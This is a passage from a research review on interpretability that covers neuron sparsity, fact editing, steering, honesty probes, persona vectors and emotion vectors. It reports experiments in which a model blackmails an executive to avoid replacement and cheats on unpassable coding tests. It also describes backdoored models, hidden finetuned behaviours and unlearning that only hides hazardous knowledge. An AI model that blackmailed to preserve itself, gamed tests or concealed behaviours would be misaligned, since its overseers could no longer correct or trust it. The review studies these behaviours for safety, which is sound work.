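The group also questions the 92.2% figure, because the Goodfire researchers left untouched one expert that the model uses for every token. Once that expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all the active neurons were ranked together, 12% would have to be kept to stay within the same loss.

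The neurons in experts may also look more selective than they are. If the router sends mostly medical words to one expert, that expert's neurons have little chance to respond to anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity therefore came from the sorting. The group hasn't run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

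Two hundred neurons were enough in one study, while 286,000 left none to spare in another, because the studies used different tests. Arora and colleagues measured only the choice between two verb forms and kept every other neuron at its average, which preserved what the sentences have in common, such as a verb coming next. In the tests by Tigges and inneratom-ai, the silenced neurons contributed nothing, and the model had to predict every possible next token almost as well as before. The small circuit explains why the model chose "have" over "has", but the model needs far more neurons to reach that choice.

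The objection is about the number of neurons and doesn't show that any of them are hard to interpret. We would also expect some growth in that number on Cammarata's account, because if a larger network has separate neurons for more specific things, more of them may apply to the same word. Still, at five seconds per description, a person would need about 400 hours to read about the 286,000 neurons behind a single token, so a large model can be hard to understand as a whole even if its neurons are readable.

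inneratom-ai asked Goodfire in particular to respond, but no reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The group also plans a study in which it will label neurons to test the 90% estimate directly. That would be more informative than another measure of sparsity, because the estimate so far rests on audits by Cammarata and his colleagues.

### Readable neurons in a distributed code

Shone and Dunlap also studied how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, so no single neuron stores it. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. To answer who wrote the fourth Gospel, a model might combine neurons for the Bible, for authors and for the name John. Each of these neurons has a clear meaning, but none identifies the fact by itself, so the code for the fact is distributed.

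Concepts can work in the same way. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) looks for groups of neurons that tend to be active together and treats each group as a feature. The groups for the different weekdays share a core set of neurons, and each day also has its own neurons that promote or suppress more specific concepts. Recognizing "Tuesday" therefore takes both the shared neurons and Tuesday's own. Similarly, the neurons in the human MTL that respond to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow are not enough to tell them apart.

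So combinations still matter, although the neurons in them are easier to interpret than most researchers thought in 2023. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* argues that neither neurons nor SAE features are fully satisfactory as basic units. A good unit should describe the model's activity accurately and remain clear when the text changes. By that standard, the units its method finds in Gemma and Llama models do better than neurons or SAE features.

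Superposition may still occur in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained models at or near full capacity compress features into nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream, but not in their MLP neurons. All the layers share one residual stream, while each has its own neurons, so the need for compression is much greater in the stream. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. On this view, researchers studying the residual stream have good reason to use SAEs or other learned directions, while those studying MLP blocks can often use the neurons directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, test how well using neurons directly works for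 detecting and steering behaviour.

None of the tests on language models compared a neuron's response to a word with its response to a picture. The "John" neuron might also add "John" when a model processes a painting of the apostle, or other neurons might do that while the "John" neuron does something different for images. Researchers would need to run the same tests on visual tokens to find out.

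The debate about the brain had confused whether a neuron has a clear meaning with whether it is part of a population code. These questions are easier to separate in a network. Roy argued that a neuron whose activity has a clear meaning can't be part of a population code. The neurons for facts are a counterexample, since each has a meaning and the model still relies on many of them. Thorpe's neurons for "green" and "square" had made the same point in theory. Networks add experimental evidence, because researchers can switch off any neuron and check whether the model still states the fact correctly.

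The MTL's code is probably also sparser than a language model's. An estimated 0.2–1% of MTL neurons respond to a given concept, whereas the largest Gemma 3 model needs more than a fifth of its neurons for each token. These figures aren't directly comparable, since predicting a token involves many concepts at once and the brain estimate counts only strong responses. But a sparser code in the MTL would still make sense, because the MTL has to store links after a single exposure, while a language model learns from small adjustments over an enormous amount of text.

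## Does locating a concept show how to change what a model does with it?

Researchers who have located a concept know where to try a change, but they can't tell from the location alone whether the change will alter what the model does, or whether a change that works for text will also work for pictures. In a 2026 test, edits that succeeded for about three quarters of written prompts showed up in fewer than a fifth of the pictures the same models generated. Steering by adding directions taken from text does improve how some models answer questions about pictures, but those experiments did not remove any directions.

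### The argument and its weak step

The hope that invariance makes models easier to change rests on an argument with four steps:

1. A model represents a concept in the same way whatever the modality.
2. Researchers can therefore find the representation in whichever modality is easiest to work with, usually text.
3. The model uses that representation when it decides what to do about the concept.
4. One change to the representation therefore changes the model's behaviour in every modality.

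In the talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Belinkov makes the optimistic case that targeted changes to neurons can precisely remove sensitive information and harmful behaviour, and that automation should extend this beyond simple tasks.

The first step holds only in part, since a concept's image and text directions differ in CLIP. It is also harder to tell what a feature represents from images than from text. Liao and colleagues scored how consistently SAE features in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-VL respond to one kind of thing, and found 0.869 for text and 0.492 for images.

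But the third step can fail even if the first is true. A thermometer tracks a room's temperature, but warming the thermometer doesn't warm the room. Similarly, a direction may reliably show that a model has detected a spider even though the model's answer depends on something else.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where a language model stores a fact and then change it there. They located facts with causal tracing, which runs the model three times. In the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so "Seattle" becomes less likely. In the third, they keep the noise but restore the activity from the first run at one token in one layer, and measure how much of the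 lost probability comes back.

Across about a thousand facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activity at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from MLP blocks, so the researchers concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers look up facts about the subject.

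They then edited one of those blocks. Its second weight matrix, $W$, turns the activity of the block's neurons, $\mathbf{k}$, into the vector that the block adds to the residual stream, $W\mathbf{k}$. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the researchers found an output $\mathbf{v}^*$ that makes the model answer "Rome", and changed the matrix to

$$W' = W + \frac{(\mathbf{v}^* - W\mathbf{k})\,(C^{-1}\mathbf{k})^\top}{\mathbf{k}^\top C^{-1}\mathbf{k}}$$

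where $\mathbf{k}$ is the neurons' activity for "Eiffel Tower" and $C$ describes which patterns of activity are common in ordinary text. Multiplying $W'$ by $\mathbf{k}$ gives exactly $\mathbf{v}^*$. The matrix $C$ keeps the disturbance to other inputs as small as possible. The edited model also gave answers consistent with the new location when the question was worded differently.

The researchers had traced the fact to the middle layers, and an edit there had worked. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing predicts where edits work, by tracing facts in GPT-J and editing them in different layers. The strength of the tracing effect in a layer barely predicted how well an edit in that layer would work, and edits often succeeded far from the traced location. When the paper tested other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact, tracing was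 related to success for one kind, but even there the choice of layer was a much better predictor.

The results are compatible because causal tracing and editing test different things. Causal tracing finds activity that carries the information later layers need to produce the answer. An edit only has to add something to the residual stream that outweighs the old answer, and edits at many layers can do that. The middle layers may still be good places to edit, but a successful edit there is not evidence that they stored the fact.

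Researchers still choose layers based on the 2022 result. For example, *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as the reason for editing layers 4–8 or 6–10 of the models tested.

### Detection and control as separate directions

The formula for the edit contains two vectors with different jobs. One is compared with the current activity and determines when the edit takes effect. The other is what the edit adds. If we call them $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{d}$, the edited block adds an extra

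$$(\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{d}$$

to the residual stream for any neuron activity $\mathbf{a}$. This is steering along $\mathbf{d}$, with a strength that depends on how much of $\mathbf{s}$ is present.

A recent case shows that finding a direction to add to a model's activity and deciding when to add it can be improved separately. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a short program that changed the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba, and made it much better at mathematics. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, by ZhiW and colleagues at UC San Diego (2026), shows that the edit is equivalent to steering, although many commentators had taken it as a sign that AI models could soon program other models' weights directly. The small model often got stuck repeating itself, so Astra built a direction from short synthetic texts with and without repetition, and pushed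 the model's activity along it. The edit worked better still when the San Diego researchers kept Astra's direction but trained a new vector to control the strength of the push.

Descriptions of SAE features can mislead researchers for a related reason. An update on the Transformer Circuits Thread gives the example of the question "What is the color of a sapphire?" Three features seemed like they might represent blue, based on the words they promote, but only one of them affected the answer when suppressed. The texts that most activated one of the others were not specifically about blue. The researchers collected ten such groups of three to five features with similar descriptions, and in each group only one feature had the expected effect. So a researcher who searched for a "blue" feature and tried the first plausible one would often wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use such a feature.

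Directions found with probes can also fail to change what a model does. In 2024, Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect when a model with a backdoor was about to behave dangerously. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues built a direction from the six questions used in that work and tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering along it. It worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone checking an unfamiliar model wouldn't know the trigger. The study is small and its models have at most 8 billion parameters, but its comparison with random directions is a useful safeguard because a strong enough push in almost any direction changes what a model does.

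Even successful steering doesn't establish what a direction means. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it was added. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards one task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. Neither result should be possible if the strength of a direction simply measured how much of one concept was present. Hewitt trained the vectors to produce these results, so directions that researchers find by ordinary methods may have more consistent effects. But the same doubt applies to any direction interpreted from steering alone, including the persona vectors that researchers use for character traits.

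### Do edits made in text reach pictures?

The editing formula suggests how well an edit made in text should carry over to a picture. Ignore $C$ for simplicity, and suppose that a photograph of the Eiffel Tower produces neuron activity $\mathbf{x}$ in the edited layer. The edit then changes the block's output by

$$\frac{\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{x}}{\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{k}}\,(\mathbf{v}^* - W\mathbf{k})$$

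If $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{k}$ are equally long, the fraction is their cosine similarity. With a similarity of 0.44, the average for image and text directions in CLIP, the photograph gets 44% of the change.

An edit that changes a model's answer for a written name may not change its answer for a photograph, even if the two share part of their representation. Suppose the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome" by 4 points in both cases, and the edit shifts this by 10 points for the written name, so that "Rome" leads by 6. If the shift for the photograph is proportional to the similarity between the two representations, a similarity of 0.44 gives a shift of 4.4, and "Rome" leads by 0.4. A similarity of 0.3 gives a shift of 3, and the model still answers "Paris" when it sees the photograph. Nobody seems to have measured this similarity for the layers that researchers usually edit in chat models.

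Early work on multimodal editing didn't test this transfer directly. In *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023) found neurons that link pictures to words in captions, without the compute-intensive gradients that Schwettmann and colleagues had used. They then edited the neurons to replace one word in a caption with another, for instance to remove a sensitive word or an object that wasn't in the picture. The neurons clearly affect the captions, but to pass test 4, the same edit would also have to change how the model answers a written question with no picture.

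*Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first benchmark for editing these models. The benchmark tests whether an edit to a model's answer or caption for a particular picture carries over to reworded questions and similar pictures while leaving unrelated answers unchanged. Existing methods worked to some extent, but the researchers considered the results barely satisfactory. Editing the vision part of a model was harder than editing the language part.

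Gao and colleagues test whether edits transfer from text to pictures in unified multimodal models, which generate both text and images. They edit a fact in text, for example so that the model says apples are blue. They then ask it for a picture of an apple without mentioning a colour, and another model judges whether the apple is blue. Their benchmark has 2,971 things to edit, including objects' colours and shapes and people's occupations.

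In a second version of the test, the edited model first describes the subject in text, then generates the picture from both the prompt and that description. The table shows the results for one editing method, PMET.

| Model | New fact in text | New fact in the model's description | New fact in picture, no description | New fact in picture, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 72.2% | 53.6% | 9.7% | 28.3% |
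| BLIP3o-4B | 76.3% | 53.2% | 18.5% | 19.3% |
| OmniGen2 | 76.2% | 52.0% | 11.4% | 16.0% |

This appears to be strong evidence against the fourth step of the argument, but two other problems account for part of the gap. First, the edits are fragile even in text. For edits to objects' attributes, success in text fell by about 70% when the prompt placed the object in a realistic scene, even though it still named the object and the attribute. The prompts for pictures are also worded differently from the sentence that the researchers edited, which may explain some of the failures. Second, the measure of success in text is lenient, because it requires only the first token of the new answer. Anthropic reported a similar limit for a different technique in 2025, finding that training a model on synthetic documents only sometimes gave it a genuine belief in the facts they contained.

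The other problem is that the models can't always draw what they have just described. BLIP3o-4B included the new fact in 53.2% of its descriptions but in only 19.3% of the pictures that followed. By then the fact was in the prompt as ordinary text, so a failure to draw it has little to do with the edit. Shapes were especially difficult, and a picture can't easily show who created something. The low scores for pictures therefore understate the effect of the edits.

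Even so, written descriptions nearly tripled Ovis-U1's score. The edit had changed what the model could state, but the change did not reach the image generator until the model put it into words. For the same neutral prompt, the edit shifted the output vectors of Ovis-U1's language model by an average cosine distance of only 0.003, compared with 0.139 in BLIP3o-4B. Gao and colleagues attribute the weak signal in Ovis-U1 partly to a fixed map that compresses these vectors before they reach the image generator. But they measured the 0.003 shift before that map, so the signal was already weak. BLIP3o-4B had a much stronger signal and still produced the new fact in fewer than one picture in five. An edit seems to need to shift the vectors both far enough and in the right direction for the image generator.

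Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activity is in the top or bottom 3% of its range. If that holds for pictures, a neuron that responds at half strength to a concept in a picture might have much less than half the effect.

### Steering pictures with directions from text

Steering avoids some of these difficulties because researchers can choose how much to change a feature. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained an SAE on CLIP's vision encoder, which the chat model LLaVA uses to process pictures. Changing the strength of a feature in the encoder changed what LLaVA wrote, even though the researchers didn't change its language model. Such a feature can't be a single control for a concept in both pictures and text, though, because the text of a prompt never passes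 through the vision encoder.

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, worked in the shared layers and in the opposite direction. They took vectors from text-only language models and added them to the multimodal chat models built on those language models. They first showed Google's PaliGemma 2 a yellow-orange square and added an SAE feature for "red" to the visual tokens. As they increased the feature's strength, the model's most likely answer moved from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. The text vector seems to have blended with the colour in the picture, since an answer driven only by the word "red" would have been less likely to pass through orange.

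They then tried to improve answers to questions about the relative positions of objects. Their best method, mean shift, takes the average activity at words that express the concept, such as words for spatial relations, and subtracts the average activity at other words in the same sentences. They chose the layer and steering strength using one set of questions and tested them on 150 others. They steered the tokens of the written question, the visual tokens, or both.

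| Model | No steering | Question steered | Picture steered | Both steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2, 3 billion parameters | 76.0% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| PaliGemma 2, 10 billion parameters | 79.3% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| Idefics3, 8 billion parameters | 73.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 80.7% |

Steering only the picture is the clearest test of whether a text direction works on visual tokens, and it had little effect. The three models got four more, one fewer and five more of the 150 questions right, differences that could easily be due to chance. Steering the question helped more. In Idefics3, each token draws only on earlier tokens, so if the question comes after the picture, steering the question can't change the picture's vectors. The improvement must then come from how the model uses the picture when it answers.

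The directions also helped on other kinds of pictures. Idefics3's accuracy at counting objects in computer-generated scenes rose from 59.8% to 94.0%, while the best written instruction raised it only to 65.1%. A gain this large suggests the model could already extract the number from the picture but often failed to use it. Across five sets of pictures and three models, mean shift raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points. Gan and colleagues compared their directions mainly with written instructions. The backdoor study shows why a comparison with random directions, tuned just as carefully, would be more convincing.

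These results only partly meet test 4. They show that a model can respond to a text direction while it processes a picture, as Luo, Darrell and Bar's experiment with task representations also did. Adding a direction shows its effect on the model, but not whether the model needs it. Testing that requires removing the direction, and none of these experiments removed "red" and then tested the model on both photographs and written questions. Schwettmann and colleagues did silence neurons, but they tested the effect only on captions.

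### Using neurons to detect and steer

A neuron has an advantage over a probe or an SAE direction because the model itself connects what the neuron detects to what it adds. Shone and Dunlap therefore describe an MLP neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. In the second part of their November 2026 work, they tested whether such neurons are useful for safety. They chose neurons using the texts that activate them most, automated descriptions, and the words that the J-lens associates with their outputs. Either an AI agent or a simple search for similar descriptions selected the neurons, so the method needed no labelled examples or additional training.

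In models with openly available weights, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors, however, steered the models about as well as trained methods did. This difference makes sense if the model represents a concept with many neurons. A detector has to catch every form that harmful text can take, and a few neurons will miss some of them, but steering with one effective vector may be enough to change an answer.

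Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to find what finetuning, or further training for a particular purpose, had changed in a model, by comparing each neuron in the finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. This works because neurons seem mostly to keep the functions they had before finetuning, so descriptions of the original neurons still apply.

*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a blind audit that tested the approach. Of 68 finetuned models, 58 had a hidden behaviour and 10 were clean controls. One model had learned to bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. Others gave hints about a secret word but never revealed it. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 models three times with each of three sets of tools.

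| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | 40% |
| The answers, plus steering along the directions that finetuning changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, plus readings from neurons | 75% |

The auditor's prompts never mentioned 2027, so the behaviour involving Israeli food never appeared in the model's answers. With the neuron readings, the auditor identified it all three times. The readings added 14 percentage points to what the other tools achieved, a substantial gain for a method that needs no training. But the auditor could compare each model with the original. If a behaviour had been present since the initial training, there would be no version without it to compare with. The same AI model also conducted and graded the audits, using the researchers' descriptions of what each model had learned to grade them.

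Removing a fact is harder than finding where finetuning changed a model. Shone and Dunlap tried to make a model get 18 facts wrong by changing the neurons involved. According to 凤凰网, 15 of the facts required changing between 44 and 273 neurons. When they changed the neurons that helped the model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead. Borges fits the remaining clues because he was also a famous Latin American writer. Removing a fact this way may therefore leave a model that gives a plausible wrong answer when giving no answer would be safer.

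### When the answer changes but the knowledge stays

Unlearning is training that aims to make a model forget something. It tests the link between representation and behaviour in practice, because developers usually judge success by the model's answers. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 publicly available models that researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, such as information that could help an attacker break into computers. The usual test uses four-option multiple-choice questions. A model that scores close to 25%, the rate for guessing, appears to have forgotten the material.

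But a model that fails to choose the right letter can still give the text of the right answer the highest probability. This was true of 14 of the 23 models on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning, so most of the methods seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Readings from neurons helped to show that in some models, text on the forbidden subject disrupts the model's processing, much as a trigger activates a backdoor. In others, the answer forms in the earlier layers and the later ones suppress it.

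A separate study from Microsoft supports this conclusion. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) reports that models which had passed standard tests of forgetting could still reveal the information when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. Hiding knowledge stops a casual user from getting a harmful answer, but it protects much less against someone who can change the model's weights. A developer who looked only at the test score would not know whether the model was protected against both.

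In these cases, training changed the behaviour but left much of the underlying knowledge in place, whereas researchers in the backdoor study had a direction that detected a behaviour but couldn't use it to change that behaviour. Pictures could make the problem worse, because a method that works by reacting to text on a subject might not react to a diagram or photograph of the same material. However, the models in this study were tested only on text.

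Developers can also decide where knowledge goes before the model learns it. In December 2025, Anthropic published a training method that confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of a model's parameters, so that developers can remove it afterwards. In July 2026, Anthropic described a version with separate modules that developers can switch on or off to control what the model knows. With this approach, developers don't have to search for the knowledge later, but it works only for subjects they think to separate in advance.

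## Can values and goals be located and changed in the same way?

Values and goals can only partly be located and changed in the same way. Researchers have found directions that make models more generous, more malicious or more likely to blackmail someone, sometimes with large effects. But a direction that represents a value as a concept may not control whether the model acts on that value, and directions that do affect behavior often change other behavior too. Almost no one has tested whether these findings carry over from text to pictures.

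### Representing a value and holding it

A model can represent honesty as a topic, for example when it summarizes an essay about lying. It can recognize honesty in others, as when it works out which witness in a story is telling the truth. It can also be disposed to act honestly, so that it tells a user about a mistake it could have hidden. A good con artist has the first two abilities but lacks the disposition. A feature could therefore respond to honesty in text, pictures and speech, and pass the first three tests of invariance, without affecting whether the model lies.

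Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found a case where a model's words and actions didn't match. They had the model Qwen 2.5-7B answer 50 moral dilemmas, sometimes with an instruction to be altruistic and sometimes with one to be selfish. The difference between the model's average activity in the two conditions gave them an altruism vector, which they added to the activity in layer 20 while the model played simple games about money. In the Dictator Game, where the model decides how much of $100 to give to another player, it gave $15 on average without the vector and up to $55 with it, so the vector changed what the model chose.

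In a game where the model could send money to a partner who had previously betrayed it, stronger steering with their forgiveness vector made the model's answers sound more forgiving, according to another model that rated them, but the steered model sent less money. Its answers were full of phrases about rebuilding confidence and proposed a cautious payment of around $30. The same thing happened in a game about punishment and in one about choosing a partner, so a researcher who read only the ratings would have thought the vector worked.

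Sun and Zhang also built vectors for what the model expects of other players. These changed its predictions about others' generosity more than the vectors for its own altruism did. The two kinds of vector had overlapping effects, so the model's own conduct and its expectations of others seem to be only partly separate.

To separate the three senses of honesty, researchers could build one direction from texts about honesty, another from stories in which a character lies or tells the truth, and a third from the model's own true and false answers to questions it can answer correctly. They would then remove each direction in turn and check whether the model can still explain what honesty is and spot a liar in a story, and whether it still tells the truth when a lie would earn a higher score. If removing the third direction made the model lie but left it able to spot liars, that would be good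 evidence of a separate disposition. The researchers would also need to remove random directions as a control.

### What honesty probes detect

Work on lie detection shows how easily researchers can mistake one concept for another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on five types of true and false statements in Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on one type worked on the others, but the probes did poorly when the model lied to please a user or when a prompt told it to pretend to be a dishonest person. In the second case, the user expects false statements, so a probe that had learned to detect unexpected statements would fail.

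A common way of training such probes is to tell the model to be honest in half of the examples and deceptive in the other half. The label then records the instruction and not what the model did. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the rate at which the two agree when both instructions are equally common:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_{\text{honest}})+d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

Here $d$ is how often the model lies under each instruction. If it never lies when told to be honest and always lies when told to deceive, the labels' agreement rate is 1, and nobody can tell from these examples whether the probe detects lies or instructions. If it lies 10% of the time under the first instruction and 70% under the second, the labels agree in 80% of cases. In the paper's experiments, probes of this kind did not consistently rank the model's actual lies above its honest answers.

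Directions based on characters have a similar problem. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) rebuilt a published direction, the difference between a model's average activity when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. On one benchmark, a randomly chosen lie scored higher than a randomly chosen honest answer only 15% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. A second version, built from characters who deny knowing things they know, flagged nearly every "I do not know", whether or not it was true. A third version worked better. It was built by writing the same denial into the model's reply after every question, then comparing the questions the model could answer with those it couldn't. This direction separated lies from honest denials in two models, and narrowly in a third. It detects a conflict between the information the model has and what it writes, which is useful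 for monitoring but isn't a disposition to lie.

A direction in a model's activations that reliably detects a concept or behaviour may still be the wrong place to intervene. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measured the angle between the direction that best detects a behaviour and the one that best controls it. The angle was close to 0° for the format of an answer, but about 83°, or nearly perpendicular, for hallucination, where a model makes things up. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a direction in Google's Gemma that distinguished settled financial outcomes from those that existed only on paper, a difference that affects how much risk people take. Steering along this direction at four strengths did not change the model's median bet.

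Some directions for recognizing things in others do affect a model's own conduct, though. In *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), models represented whether a user wanted feedback more reliably than they acted on it. Steering along the direction for this representation changed whether they gave feedback, and random directions of the same size did not have the same effect. The direction was almost perpendicular to one that researchers fitted to the models' replies, so the models apparently had the relevant information but often failed to use it.

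### Characters that a model can play

The best-known method for finding dispositions is the persona vector, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for traits such as sycophancy, hallucination and evil. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. An automated procedure elicits answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and the vector is the difference between the model's average activity in the two groups. Developers can measure activity along the vector to monitor the trait, or subtract the vector to suppress it. Sun and Zhang used the same method.

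Models learn some of these directions before developers train them to be assistants. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous characters from checkpoints saved during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. A model has to represent malicious people to predict what they say in novels and forums, but it may or may not use the same representation when it writes as itself.

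*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives good evidence that values and goals can be located and changed in the same way. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on the car advice suggested robbing a bank.

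Researchers at OpenAI ran an SAE on GPT-4o before and after such training and ranked its 2.1 million features by how much their activity had increased on 44 test questions. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly produced malicious answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds most to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. So in this case, a feature that recognizes a kind of person in text also controls how the model behaves.

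The feature also gave early warning of misalignment, since its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The feature separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the approach on four open-weight models. Steering a single feature in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering in the opposite direction brought misaligned models close to their original rates of misalignment. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

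Misalignment covers several behaviours that don't share a single location in the network. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Each of the misaligned models had a different mixture of bad behaviours, and none of these mixtures matched the effect of a single feature.

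### Emotions that change what a model does

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an even larger effect on behavior from directions that represent emotions rather than values. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To find the direction for an emotion, they averaged the model's activity over the stories for that emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

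The researchers first tested whether these vectors affect preferences. The model chose between pairs of 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. The researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" more strongly tended to have lower ones (−0.74). The researchers then added a vector at the words describing half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. With these changes, an activity that the model would otherwise choose half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

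Across 35 emotions, the size of an emotion's steering effect had a correlation of 0.85 with that emotion's original correlation with the ratings. Detection and control were therefore linked here, unlike for hallucination. But steering the description of an activity may change how the model understands the activity without changing what it wants, just as a person would be less keen on a party after hearing that it was hostile.

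The blackmail experiment is harder to explain this way. The model plays an email assistant at a company, where it learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The table shows how often the model blackmailed him when the researchers added or subtracted a vector 5% as large as the model's typical activity.

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
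| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Steering in an arbitrary direction would be unlikely to produce such consistently opposite effects. The vectors had similar effects on programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5% of attempts when steered away from "desperate" and about 70% when steered towards it. In one example, the steered model cheated but its written reasoning showed no sign of desperation, so someone who read only the transcript would have missed the cause.

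The blackmail results come from an early version of the model because the final version too often recognized the scenario as a test. The blackmail rates can also be misleading. Strong steering towards "angry" reduced blackmail, but only because the model told the whole company about the affair, so it had nothing left to threaten with.

The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, including the emotions of characters in a story, rather than a lasting mood or motive of the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for the present speaker's emotions and the other speaker's, but neither is specific to the assistant. When the user speaks, the "present speaker" direction represents the user's emotions. The researchers also looked for a direction that held a character's emotion throughout a conversation, but did not find a convincing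 one. A developer who wants to change a stable motive may therefore find only a representation that the model rebuilds whenever it is relevant.

### Preferences spread over thousands of choices

Some values become visible only when researchers compare many decisions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 language models choose between pairs of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They then looked for a utility, a number for how much the model values each outcome, that would explain the choices. Each outcome $x$ has an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, the researchers calculated

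$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

The model should choose $x$ with probability equal to the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, this probability is 84%.

These utilities explained the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to $10, and $10 to a kayak. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from a model's activity while it read about a single outcome, and were more accurate in larger models.

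The method revealed preferences that might contradict the models' answers to direct questions about them. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Researchers can't read this exchange rate from any single answer. They have to fit a curve to the model's answers about different numbers of lives, and 500 outcomes give 124,750 possible pairs to compare. Finding a feature for "Japan" or "human life" would not reveal the exchange rate, no matter how invariant the feature was.

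Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's preferences by further training, not by steering along the directions their probes had found. They simulated a citizens' assembly with a language model, using profiles from US census data, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the assembly's choices. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. On open questions, such as which painting it would save from a fire, the share of answers naming the highest-utility outcome fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. Training therefore shifted the model's stated preferences without anyone having to locate them, but the model often doesn't follow those preferences when it answers freely. The probes show that information about the preferences is present in the model's activity. Whether changing activity along the probes' directions would change the model's choices is still an open question.

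### Goals, known and hidden
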